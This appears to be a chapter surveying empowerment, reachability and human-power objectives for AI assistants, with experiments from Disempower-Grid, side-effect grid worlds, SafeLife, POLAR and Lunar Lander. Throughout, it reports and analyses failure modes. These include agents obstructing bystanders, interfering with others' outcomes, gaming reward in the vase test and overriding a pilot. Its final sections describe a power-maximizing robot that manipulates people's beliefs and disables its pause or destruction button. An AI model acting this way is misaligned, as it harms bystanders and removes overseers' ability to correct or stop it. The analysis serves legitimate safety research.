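The family's extra wealth came from growth, but a measure of the family's options would rise just as much if an assistant took that wealth from somebody else. Power isn't always scarce. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. But if they want different toppings and won't defer, one person can be sure of getting what they want only if the others can't prevent it.

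Claire Yang and colleagues give a more realistic example in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. An assistant that handles a manager's calendar keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to coordinate their work. If there are ten rooms, an assistant that maximized the manager's options would reserve all of them, because holding ten rooms gives the manager 3.3 bits of choice, even if the manager only ever needs one.

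#### The Disempower-Grid experiments

Yang and colleagues built a set of simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid to find out how often an assistant reduces other people's options. Each world is a 5-by-5 grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant that works only for the user. The user starts in a spot where boxes can trap it. The user and the bystander each head for a goal square, and each earns a point and gets a new goal whenever it arrives. The assistant learns by trial and error in episodes of 50 steps.

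The paper measured empowerment as the amount of information that an agent's first move gives about its position three steps later, if everyone moves at random after that first move. The bystander counted as "disempowered" if its total empowerment over an episode was lower with the trained assistant than with an assistant that acted at random.

One version of the assistant maximized the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Yang and colleagues tested both at four levels of capability, with 100 randomly generated layouts at each. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

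| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The study counts any loss to the bystander as disempowerment, however small, so an assistant that affected the bystander purely by chance would disempower it in about half of the layouts. Most of these rates, which range from 27% to 96%, are not far from that. The 96% rate is clearly much worse than chance, but the 31% and 27% rates are better than chance and mean that the bystander usually did at least as well as it would have with a random assistant.

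Because harm is measured by comparison with a random assistant, the rates include failures to help as well as active harm. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left it there because freeing it would never have benefited the user. An assistant that moved boxes at random could have freed it by accident.

In other layouts, the assistant did get in the way. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them back pushed them toward the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Yang and colleagues saw this when the assistant maximized the user's empowerment, but not when it pursued the user's goal. Another assistant arranged the boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way.

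Greater capability didn't steadily increase the harm. For the assistant that maximized empowerment, the rise from 43% to 56% was not statistically significant, but the later fall to 31% was. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to hurt the bystander by accident. The further drop to 27% is too small to mean much with 100 layouts per condition.

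The two objectives differed most when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues think that the goal-pursuing assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had already accounted for those movements and had less reason to stop them. If that explanation is right, the low rate comes more from how the assistant calculated the score than from empowerment itself, and a different way of predicting the bystander might bring the freezing back.

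Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which an assistant must disempower a bystander. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ, compared with the random assistant. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions over an episode, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. The bystander is worse off overall if

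η × δ > ε.

The proof is mostly routine, but it shows why the objective matters. A layout may offer many opportunities to help the user at the bystander's expense, but the bystander loses only if the assistant takes them often enough.

The obvious remedy is to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in 110 other layouts, in which agents had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a far higher rate than in the random layouts. When the assistant maximized the sum instead, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached its goals more often, but the user reached its own significantly less often.

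The joint objective requires a choice of weights, which were equal here. It also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do. That is easy with one bystander on a small grid, but it would be much harder in an office, where the assistant may never have met most of the people who need a room.

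## Freezing the world to keep states reachable

The assistants in Disempower-Grid got in a bystander's way while working for someone else. A system that protects options can obstruct people even when it has nobody to help, because people use up options all the time. Someone who eats a sandwich, for example, can no longer wrap it up or give it away. A machine that loses points whenever states become unreachable therefore has a reason to take the sandwich away before someone eats it, as Victoria Krakovna explained in her interview on AXRP. She calls this interference, and she warned that an agent with this incentive might also try to gain control of its surroundings to keep them stable and prevent people from eliminating options.

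### Measuring loss against a baseline

The penalty β × d from the omelette example depends on two choices. The baseline, written s′, is the state with which the penalty compares the present state s. The deviation d measures how far the present state falls short of it. One natural deviation is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

unreachability = 1 − R(s; s′).

This reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible act, so a robot that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more at no extra cost. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to fix this. It averages the losses over every state y:

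relative reachability = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where |S| is the number of states and the maximum with zero leaves out any gains.

A room with two vases has four states, since each vase can be intact or broken. With γ = 1, breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for 0.75. The penalty grows with the damage but levels off fast. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first still adds 0.5, but once the robot has broken ten, breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001.

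Attainable utility compares goals instead of states:

attainable utility = (1/G) × Σ |V(s′) − V(s)|, over G goals,

where V is the largest discounted reward that the agent could collect under a goal. The absolute value makes the agent pay for gains in ability as well as losses. A designer can also apply this rule to reachability, or count only losses in attainable utility.

There are three common baselines at time t. The raised number gives the step from which the agent does nothing:

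- Starting state, s′ = s₀: the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction, s′ = s_t⁽⁰⁾: the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- Stepwise inaction, s′ = s_t⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾: the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed damage. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The usual correction is to imagine the agent idle from both states onward and compare the two futures. Each V (or R) in the penalty becomes

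rollout value = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵏ V(s_k), for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on,

where s_k is the state after k more idle steps.

### Four tests in very small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested these combinations in grid worlds with at most a few dozen squares. Their agents learned over 10,000 episodes, and each result is an average over 20 runs. On their scale, 1 is the best possible behavior and 0 is the bad behavior the test is meant to reveal.

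In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. The agent can reach the goal equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it mostly left the sushi alone. With the starting state as baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 because the agent knocked the dish off the belt to keep the sushi from being eaten. Every penalty scored close to 1 with either inaction baseline, because the person eats the sushi in those baselines too. Unreachability also passed with the starting state as baseline, but only because the agent could never return to that state whatever it did, so the penalty was always 1 and had no influence.

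The vase test checks whether an agent undoes its own good work. A vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns 50 points for removing it. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Agents with an unreachability or relative reachability penalty, using the inaction baseline and γ = 0.99, scored 0. They rescued the vase, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt to break. In the inaction baseline the vase is broken, and a world with a safe vase is a few steps away from that, so the agent received a small penalty at every step until it let the vase break. A medical system with the same penalty could have a reason to let patients die after curing them.

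Krakovna later became less enthusiastic about this test. She said on AXRP that in her first version the agent kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect more reward, so she had to change the layout. She now thinks that a better reward, given for every step in which the vase is intact, would remove the problem. That requires the designer to specify more of the task's purpose, which is harder when the task involves a cure instead of a vase.

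The box test checks whether a penalty reflects the size of the damage. A box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes it permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so unreachability gave both the maximum penalty and scored 0 with every baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

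In the off-switch test, someone switches the agent off before it reaches its goal unless it disables the switch. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to disable the switch if they counted only losses. An agent that does nothing gets switched off and can then reach very little, so staying on loses no options by comparison. Counting gains as well as losses prevented this, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it also discourages an agent from making desirable changes.

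| Baseline | Deviation | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Starting state | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Fail if γ < 1 | Fail | Pass |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, losses only | Pass | Fail if γ < 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction | Attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Mixed | Pass | Fail |
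| Inaction | Either of these, all changes | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | No result |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass | No result |

None of the designs tested on all four problems passed every one. The stepwise baseline could not be run on the off-switch test because its code assumed a world without chance events, but it did best on the other three.

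These are early results under favorable conditions. The agents stored a separate value for every situation, which is feasible only in tiny worlds, and they had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. The researchers also chose the weight for each penalty that gave the best true performance, a score the agent never saw and nobody would have for a real task.

### Trouble with doing nothing

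"Doing nothing" is easy to define in a grid world and much harder elsewhere. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. An agent whose driving is compared with that crash would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

The stepwise baseline also gives an agent no reason to clean up after itself. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for this expected damage when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes it. From then on, the default outcome is an open door and a broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. A baseline that starts from the initial state, when the door was still shut, does give the agent a reason to close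 it. Krakovna had preferred the stepwise baseline because it stopped agents from undoing their work, but sometimes we want an agent to undo what it did, as with the open door.

According to the 2020 paper, side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Its method therefore rewards the agent for being able to complete a random future task. This reward alone leads to interference. By the paper's definition, an agent interferes if, with no task to do, it can score higher by departing from its default behavior.

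The paper's smallest example has two states, which we can think of as "sandwich" and "no sandwich". By default the first turns into the second, but the agent can prevent that. Interfering pays if

F(sandwich) > (1 − γ) × F(no sandwich),

where F is the probability that a future task will require that state. At γ = 0.99, the agent leaves the sandwich alone only if tasks that require its absence are at least a hundred times as likely as tasks that require the sandwich.

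To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both have completed it:

credit = E[γ^max(n, n′)],

where n and n′ are the numbers of steps that the real agent and the reference agent need. If the person has eaten the sandwich in the reference agent's world, n′ is infinite, and saving the sandwich earns nothing. In a world without chance, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline, and the paper proves that interference never pays there.

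In a new version of the sushi test, agents without the reference agent interfered once per episode, and agents with it never did. The method also avoided side effects in the vase test, the box test and a puzzle with two boxes. A simple reward for reversibility prevented none of the damage in the box test or the puzzle. These results come from exact calculation, which ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. When a neural network estimated the values, the reference agent still cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. But agents using the method caused 0.53 side effects per episode with two boxes and 1.04 with three, compared with 2 and 3 for an agent with no penalty.

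The proof doesn't cover chance events. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna imagines a person who has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. If the person is coming, the agent should leave the sushi alone, but if not, destroying it is a side effect. Averaging over the two cases gives the wrong comparison in both. She tentatively suggests replaying the simulator's random numbers to find out what would have happened, but doubts that this would work in the real world.

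A baseline that runs from the beginning also becomes less relevant over time. After ten years of work, the agent would be comparing the world with one in which it had been idle for ten years. Krakovna suggested resetting the baseline after each subtask, but called that ad hoc and said there may be no elegant answer.

### From grid worlds to software tools

*SafeLife* is a test world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced it, said that relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, got attainable utility to work there, with billions of possible states. Their agent received

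r(s, a) − (λ/G) × Σ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|,

where Q is the best result still attainable under a goal after the given action, and λ is the weight of the penalty. They used only one goal, which came from a network that compressed each view of the game into a single number.

On four tasks, the penalized agent caused about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% of the side effects that an ordinary agent caused. It earned less reward on only one task. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes many goals harder at once, so one arbitrary goal can represent the rest. They may be partly right, but the choice of goal also seems to matter, because a goal made from a random formula did worse on most tasks.

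Turner and colleagues also tested a penalty on any difference from the starting state. It prevented more damage than the attainable utility penalty on two of the tasks where little changed on its own. On the one task where new cells appeared at random, an agent with this penalty usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. With the attainable utility penalty at five times its standard weight, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

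Progress since then has been modest. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, found that low impact is hard even to define. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still describes these measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, partly because they require an agent to observe the whole state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline because it penalizes each action only once and doesn't penalize inaction, although the example of the open door shows a weakness of this baseline.

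*Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates reversibility from experience. After each action the agent waits up to K steps to see whether it returns to the earlier state, and it records y = 1 if it does and y = 0 if not. It then updates its estimate Φ:

Φ ← (1 − α)Φ + αy,

where α is a small learning rate. The estimate approaches the probability that the agent does return within K steps, which may be much lower than the probability that it could. An agent that always walks forward would learn that walking is irreversible.

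*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the future-task and attainable utility methods still protect only the agent's own options. Limiting an agent's own abilities also does not necessarily limit what it brings about through other things.

Much of the recent work is about language models that operate software. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces this work back to the reachability penalties. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a program can always cut back such an agent's context, but can only partly undo what the agent has done to the outside world.

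In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that allows a change only if it can find a sequence of steps that would undo it, with the weakest step scoring at least 0.80. They tested it with six language models in simulated customer service for an airline, a store and a phone company. On the airline tasks, four of the six models earned 0.11 to 0.18 more reward with the gate, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all three areas, average reward rose in only 8 of the 18 pairings of model and area. The stronger models often did worse with the gate, and one's reward on the store tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

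Kang and colleagues don't establish why, and they note that reward doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented. One plausible reason is that customers often contact a store for something final, such as a cancellation. A gate that blocks final actions therefore blocks the task itself, though it could require confirmation instead.

### Keeping a person from committing

An assistant that maximizes a person's options can have the same trouble with final acts. Maximizing empowerment worked well in Du and colleagues' grid tests, where assistants that guessed the person's goal sometimes left a block on the goal square. Guessing worked better when the person started in a corner, succeeding in 90% of trials even when the assistant considered every square a possible goal. In the failures, the person stood next to the block and gave no further clues. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two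 methods, since maximizing empowerment would then move the block away. Knowing the goal was much faster, though. When the person started in the center, trials took 1.91 steps on average with an assistant that knew the goal, less than half as many as with one that maximized empowerment.

Their larger experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program shared the controls and knew the player's last 20 actions, but couldn't see the flags. During training it earned a reward for landing in the right place, and one version also earned a bonus for the player's empowerment. Du and colleagues again used the variance of end states as a proxy for empowerment, this time from ten random continuations of the game.

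The first tests used simulated pilots. A pilot that pressed the wrong button 30% of the time landed successfully in 11.6% of attempts when flying alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. For a pilot with slow reactions, the two copilots did about equally well.

Then 20 people played 50 rounds with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the copilots differed. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the game easier (6.4 versus 5.55 on a seven-point scale). This was the only survey difference that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the empowerment copilot kept the lander steadier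 but gave them less control over sideways movement.

The bonus in this study had a weight of only 0.001. When Du and colleagues raised the weight too far, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A lander in the air can still end up in many places, but landing leaves it with only one final position, so the player's goal was close to the worst outcome by the copilot's measure.

Cannell and Stephen Zhao disagreed about this result in the discussion of Cannell's essay. Cannell attributed it to tuning and too short a horizon. Most machine-learning systems fail at some settings, and this game ends at touchdown, so nothing the crew might do after landing counts. If fuel were limited and a safe landing led to years of life on a mission, landing would maximize empowerment. Zhao replied that this misses the point. People sometimes want to commit themselves at the expense of their options,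 as protesters do when they let someone tie them to a tree. If more empowerment can make things worse, empowerment isn't safe to maximize.

Cannell is right that a game this short can't refute a claim about long horizons. But the copilot that worked also earned a reward for landing in the right place, so its incentive to land didn't depend on empowerment. Raising the weight on empowerment moves the system toward Cannell's proposal to maximize empowerment and little else.

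A longer horizon would also help less than he suggests. Suppose the lander can still reach eight sites, and each offers the crew the same number of different futures. Landing at one gives up seven eighths of those futures, or 3 bits. A maximizer with a long horizon would therefore wait to land until the fuel was about to run out, or land sooner if leftover fuel were useful on the ground. A pilot who already knows which site she wants gains nothing from the delay.

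*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) partly supports Cannell. It proves that with a long enough horizon, empowerment gives a lower bound on the average reward people achieve. The proof assumes that people choose better actions more often and that their goals are spread evenly over all possible goals. The bound applies to an average over those goals, so we can infer little from it about a person whose particular goal closes off options.

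*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids the conflict with a programming assistant that writes only text a language model can predict well enough, then stops. The programmer makes the design decisions, and the assistant has no way to block them.

### What waiting is worth

Economists use a version of option value to determine when to stop waiting. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) studied whether to build on wild land when its value is uncertain and construction is irreversible. They showed that the chance to learn more is a reason to hold back, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

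A small example shows the logic. Developing a nature reserve now is worth 6. If the owners wait, they will learn whether the untouched reserve is worth 10 or 0. If it is worth 0, they can still develop it, but late development is worth only 4. With a probability p that the reserve is valuable, waiting is worth

10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p.

| Chance that the reserve is valuable | Develop now | Wait, learn, then choose | Preserve forever |
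|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 in 3 | 6 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 5 | 6 | 5.2 | 2 |

At even odds, someone who ignored the chance to learn would develop, because 6 is more than 5. Counting that chance raises the value of waiting to 7, which makes waiting the better choice. At one in five, the owners should develop now. The difference between the last two columns is the value of being able to develop later, which is 2 at even odds and 3.2 at one in five.

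Maximizing undiscounted reachability means waiting in every row. The owners can reach both states from the reserve, for an average of 1, but only one from the development, for an average of 0.5. These scores don't depend on the odds or the value of the land. Discounting doesn't change the choice either, since at γ = 0.9 the scores are 0.95 and 0.5.

Maximizing the measure also means preserving the reserve after the owners have learned that it is worthless, because developing it would still make a state unreachable. The owners would end up in the last column, which at even odds is worth 5, less than developing immediately. In Arrow and Fisher's analysis, people keep an option open to make a better choice later, and they eventually make that choice.

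### No physical act is fully reversible

Strictly speaking, nothing in the physical world goes back exactly to how it was. Every footstep and every lamp spreads heat into its surroundings, and under the second law of thermodynamics such spreading practically never reverses itself. If 100 gas molecules move freely around a box, the chance of finding all of them in the left half at a given moment is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A living room contains about 10²⁷ molecules, so the chance of finding all of them in one half is far smaller still.

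If the state includes the position of every molecule, no policy ever restores the starting state. Unreachability is 1 whether a robot smashes a vase or stands still, so it can't guide the robot, just as it couldn't in the sushi test. Relative reachability does no better, because small disturbances grow. If the robot lifts an arm, the air is soon arranged entirely differently from how it would have been if the robot hadn't. Almost no exact state in one future is reachable in the other, so almost every action gets close to the maximum penalty.

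Krakovna and colleagues offer a partial way out, which is to give credit for getting near a state:

R(x; y) = max (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ E[e^(−δ(x_t, y))], over all policies,

where x_t is the state after t steps and δ is the distance between two states. The result then depends on what δ measures. If it measures how much matter has moved, opening a window in a room of 40 cubic meters, which holds about 48 kilograms of air, is a bigger change than smashing a one-kilogram vase.

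Somebody therefore has to decide which differences count. In SafeLife, the score for side effects covered only the green cells, so an agent could destroy cells of other colors without affecting the score. Krakovna hopes that an agent will learn suitable features from the tasks people give it. A household robot, for example, would learn about vases and not about molecules. She had not tried this idea when she described it on AXRP.

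Even with suitable features, it's unclear how far a measure should follow an action's consequences. Taking a different route to work may change who is born decades later. If the measure counts such effects, no action has a low impact, but if it ignores them, an agent can use them to achieve its goal. In an example that Krakovna discussed in the interview, an agent gives someone apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast because this will eventually change how that person votes.

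Even in software, an action may not be fully reversible, although a computer can restore a file perfectly. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested restoration with tools that language models use. For Git, which tracks versions of files, they had to specify what "exact" restoration covers, and they left out timestamps and some of the internal history. Restoring a file also can't take back information that has already reached an outsider.

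In another test, a colleague edited a file after the agent had. Restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the original text and erased the colleague's work. Merging the two versions preserved that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but the program couldn't resolve overlapping edits by itself. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also deleted a row someone else had since added.

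## A measure of human power designed against these failures

Empowerment, reachability and attainable value all assume a perfect planner, and each scores a single agent. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a score that assumes people are fallible and covers whole populations. In 2026 they derived a revised version from axioms. They want an AI system, which they call the robot, to raise this score without guessing what anyone wants.

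### One person's power

The robot needs a model of the world, a list of goals that people might conceivably have, and a prediction of how a person would behave if they had each goal. A goal is a set of states. "Living by the sea", for example, covers every state in which the person lives by the sea. The person's capability for a goal g is the chance that they attain it, discounted for delay:

C(g) = 1 if the goal already holds, and otherwise γ × E[C(g) one step later].

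C(g) is zero if the world reaches a final state in which the goal doesn't hold. C(g) resembles reachability for the actual person instead of a perfect planner, but it also averages over other people's behavior and the robot's own future actions. A robot that would always block a goal therefore gets no credit for that goal.

The person's power combines these capabilities:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, over all possible goals,

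where ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 and sets how much reliability matters. Someone who can choose among k goals with certainty scores log₂ k, the same as with empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham derive each part of the formula from a condition. They add up a separate term for each goal so that a goal equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which situation gives more power. The exponent ζ reflects a preference for reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes scores log₂(2) = 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, which makes each of four outcomes attainable half the time, scores log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits. The logarithm makes the scores for unrelated parts of a person's life add up, which causes problems later.

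They prefer ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs scores log₂ k, and someone who leaves it to chance scores −log₂ k. The encrypted keyboard, with 10,000 futures and no way to aim for any of them, scores 13.3 bits of empowerment but −13.3 bits of power.

### How long a menu should be

The clearest difference from the older measures concerns long menus. Suppose a person's chance of picking an item is proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how rational they are and only the item they want has any value. At β = 3, they pick the right item about 20 times as often as any particular wrong one. With k items, their capability for each is

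C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

Longer menus offer more goals but make each one less attainable, and the score peaks at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19.

| Items on the menu | Chance of getting the intended item | Power, bits | Plain log-count, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 74% | 2.1 | 3 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| 364 | 5% | 0 | 8.5 |
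| 1,000 | 2% | −1.4 | 10 |

A menu of 364 items is worth no more than a menu of one. (Scores can go below zero here because only the menu items count as goals. The general definition also includes a goal that the present situation satisfies, which keeps the score from going negative but doesn't change the best menu length.) Organizing the menu also helps. If the person reaches the thousand items through three successive choices among ten, the same model gives 2.4 bits, ignoring the delay.

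The best menu length depends heavily on both ζ and β. With ζ = 1.1 the best menu has about 190 items, and with ζ = 3 it has nine or ten. The best length is about 6 items for someone with β = 2 and 54 for someone with β = 4, so a robot that assumed β = 2 for a person with β = 4 would withhold most of the items that person could handle.

### Confirmations and promises

A robot that allows for mistakes also has a reason to check an order before carrying it out. Suppose someone wants either A or B and presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The robot acts once it has received k matching presses in a row, and starts over if they don't match. With γ = 0.99, the person's capability is 0.891 for k = 1, 0.964 for k = 2 and 0.958 for k = 3. The robot would therefore ask for one confirmation, which lowers the chance of a wrong result from 10% to 1.2%. In the 2025 version, the robot asks for two confirmations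 because the formula leaves out the delay during the successful round.

This calculation assumes that the robot values only the person's power at the moment of choosing. Heitzig and Potham expect a robot that also values the person's later power to ask more often, because carrying out an irreversible order ends the choice. The robot must obey eventually, because it would get no credit for either goal if it never obeyed. This makes it better than the Lunar Lander copilot, which had no such reason to let the player land, but it still has some incentive to delay.

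Promises help for a similar reason. In one of the 2025 examples, a robot can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the robot simply does A, the person can attain one goal and scores 0 bits. If it secretly plans to respond to the buttons but hasn't labeled them, the person can only guess and scores −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to doing what the labels say, a person who never presses the wrong one scores 1 bit. The robot would also follow norms such as driving on the right, because people plan around them.

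An optional addition deals with options that last only as long as the robot permits them. The robot plans as though it might break down or turn against people at any step. A ferry it operates would then score lower than an equally fast bridge, since the bridge would still be there afterward.

### Many people, over time

To combine people's scores, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), over all people,

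where ξ (xi) controls how much inequality matters. Suppose two managers share ten meeting rooms and each can choose freely among the rooms they hold. With ξ = 1, an even split scores 1.32 bits, while nine rooms for one and one for the other scores −0.15. An assistant that maximized P would therefore not reserve every room for one manager, as an assistant devoted to that manager might. The robot generally divides resources equally unless a large share gives disproportionately more power than a small one.

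The formula is meant to protect a person's last bit of choice. If ξ = 1, no gain to one other person who starts with 1 bit can make up for taking someone from 1 bit to zero. But gains to two such people can if each ends up with more than 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham show that the protection holds against gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 other people, so protecting someone against gains to a million people would require a ξ of about 20.

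The long-term score treats time and chance in a similar way:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_rᵘ × 2^(−ηPᵤ))^ρ], for u = 0, 1, 2 and so on,

where Pᵤ is the population's score u steps from now, γ_r is the robot's discount factor, and η (eta) and ρ (rho) set its aversion to uneven power over time and to uncertainty. With η = ρ = 1 and no discounting, two periods at 2 bits score 1, while one period at 1 bit and another at 3 score 0.68.

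Under these formulas, every additional person lowers the score, because each person adds a positive amount to the sum in P. Two people with 2 bits each score 1 bit together, but either alone would score 2. A death therefore raises the score unless the model still counts the dead as people without power. Similarly, a future that ends early can score higher than one that continues, because it has fewer terms in L. Neither paper works out these consequences, though Heitzig and Potham do expect problems with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human.

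Another weakness is that the score favors saving. It counts what a family could do with the money it has left, so spending on a concert still lowers the family's later power. A preference for even power over time weakens the robot's incentive to discourage such spending, but it gives the robot no reason to value the concert.

### The soft policy, and one experiment

The robot doesn't always take the action with the highest score. It chooses action a with probability proportional to

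2^(β_r × Q(a)),

where Q(a) is the long-term score it expects after that action and β_r sets how strongly it favors better scores. At β_r = 5, it takes an action that scores one bit higher 32 times as often. The designers chose this soft maximization because their score probably misses some aspects of power, and a full maximizer might drive those to extremes.

They tested the 2025 version in a small grid with one robot and one simulated person. A locked door stood between the person and a goal square, and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot had no information about which square was the goal, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. The program first learned how the person would behave for each goal and then trained the robot, with β_r = 5 and ζ = 2. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

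This result is encouraging, but Du and colleagues' assistant had already helped a trapped person in a grid by maximizing empowerment. The new experiment had no bystander, idle switches or confusing menu, so it didn't test the features that distinguish the new score. Heitzig and Potham call the experiment a proof of concept and are unsure whether the second stage of training will reliably converge in larger worlds.

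### The switch panel again

The additivity condition appears to bring back the panel of idle switches. This is an inference from the formulas, and it goes as follows. Suppose two parts of a person's life don't affect each other, and every combination of a goal from one and a goal from the other is a possible goal. The chance of attaining both is the product of the separate chances, so

Σ Σ (C₁ × C₂)^ζ = Σ C₁^ζ × Σ C₂^ζ,

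and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For someone who makes no mistakes, eight careers and a panel of twenty switches therefore score 3 and 20 bits, just as with empowerment. Even if the person sets each switch wrongly 1% of the time, the panel is worth 19.4 bits, so the robot would still choose it over the careers.

Additivity is exact only if the person's accuracy with one switch doesn't depend on the others. The people in the menu example don't meet this condition, because they become careless when they are unlikely to get the whole pattern right. For such a person, with β = 3 and switches set one at a time, the score peaks at 6.4 bits with ten switches and falls to −0.7 with twenty. Modeling human error therefore makes the best panel smaller, but a ten-switch panel still scores higher than eight careers, which are worth only 2.1 bits to the same person.

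The panel would score nothing if no goal on the list mentioned it. But someone would have to choose the goals on the list, which is the problem of weighting states in another form. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such a list can distort the score because some goals come in many more variations than others. Their alternative makes every state a possible goal, so it counts every setting of the panel. The panel also undermines the protection of a person's last bit of choice, because one light switch can supply that bit.

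### Side effects the designers concede

To raise people's chances of attaining their goals, the robot may also change what they believe about each other. Suppose two neighbors decide separately whether to help maintain a shared road. If both help, each has a 3/4 chance of attaining their goal. If only one helps, the helper's chance is 1/3 and the other's is 1. If neither helps, each has a 1/6 chance. Helping is therefore a neighbor's best choice only if the other won't help. The robot can get both to help by making each believe that the other won't, and this scores higher on its objective than correct beliefs that leave one neighbor with a 1/3 chance. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts.

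The robot may also resist being switched off. In one calculation, where its help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 on the model's scale, it leaves a pause button working only if it expects the person to press it on fewer than about one in eleven steps. It disables a button that would destroy it unless it estimates that the person is very unlikely to press it, because destruction would end its help permanently. This is a weak form of corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct or stop the system.

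The same reasoning makes the robot very cautious about dangerous options. In an example from the 2025 paper, a person with 100 attainable goals might want a pill that causes a permanent coma. The robot provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step. Most people would approve of this caution, but the robot might apply similar reasoning to risky careers or emigration.

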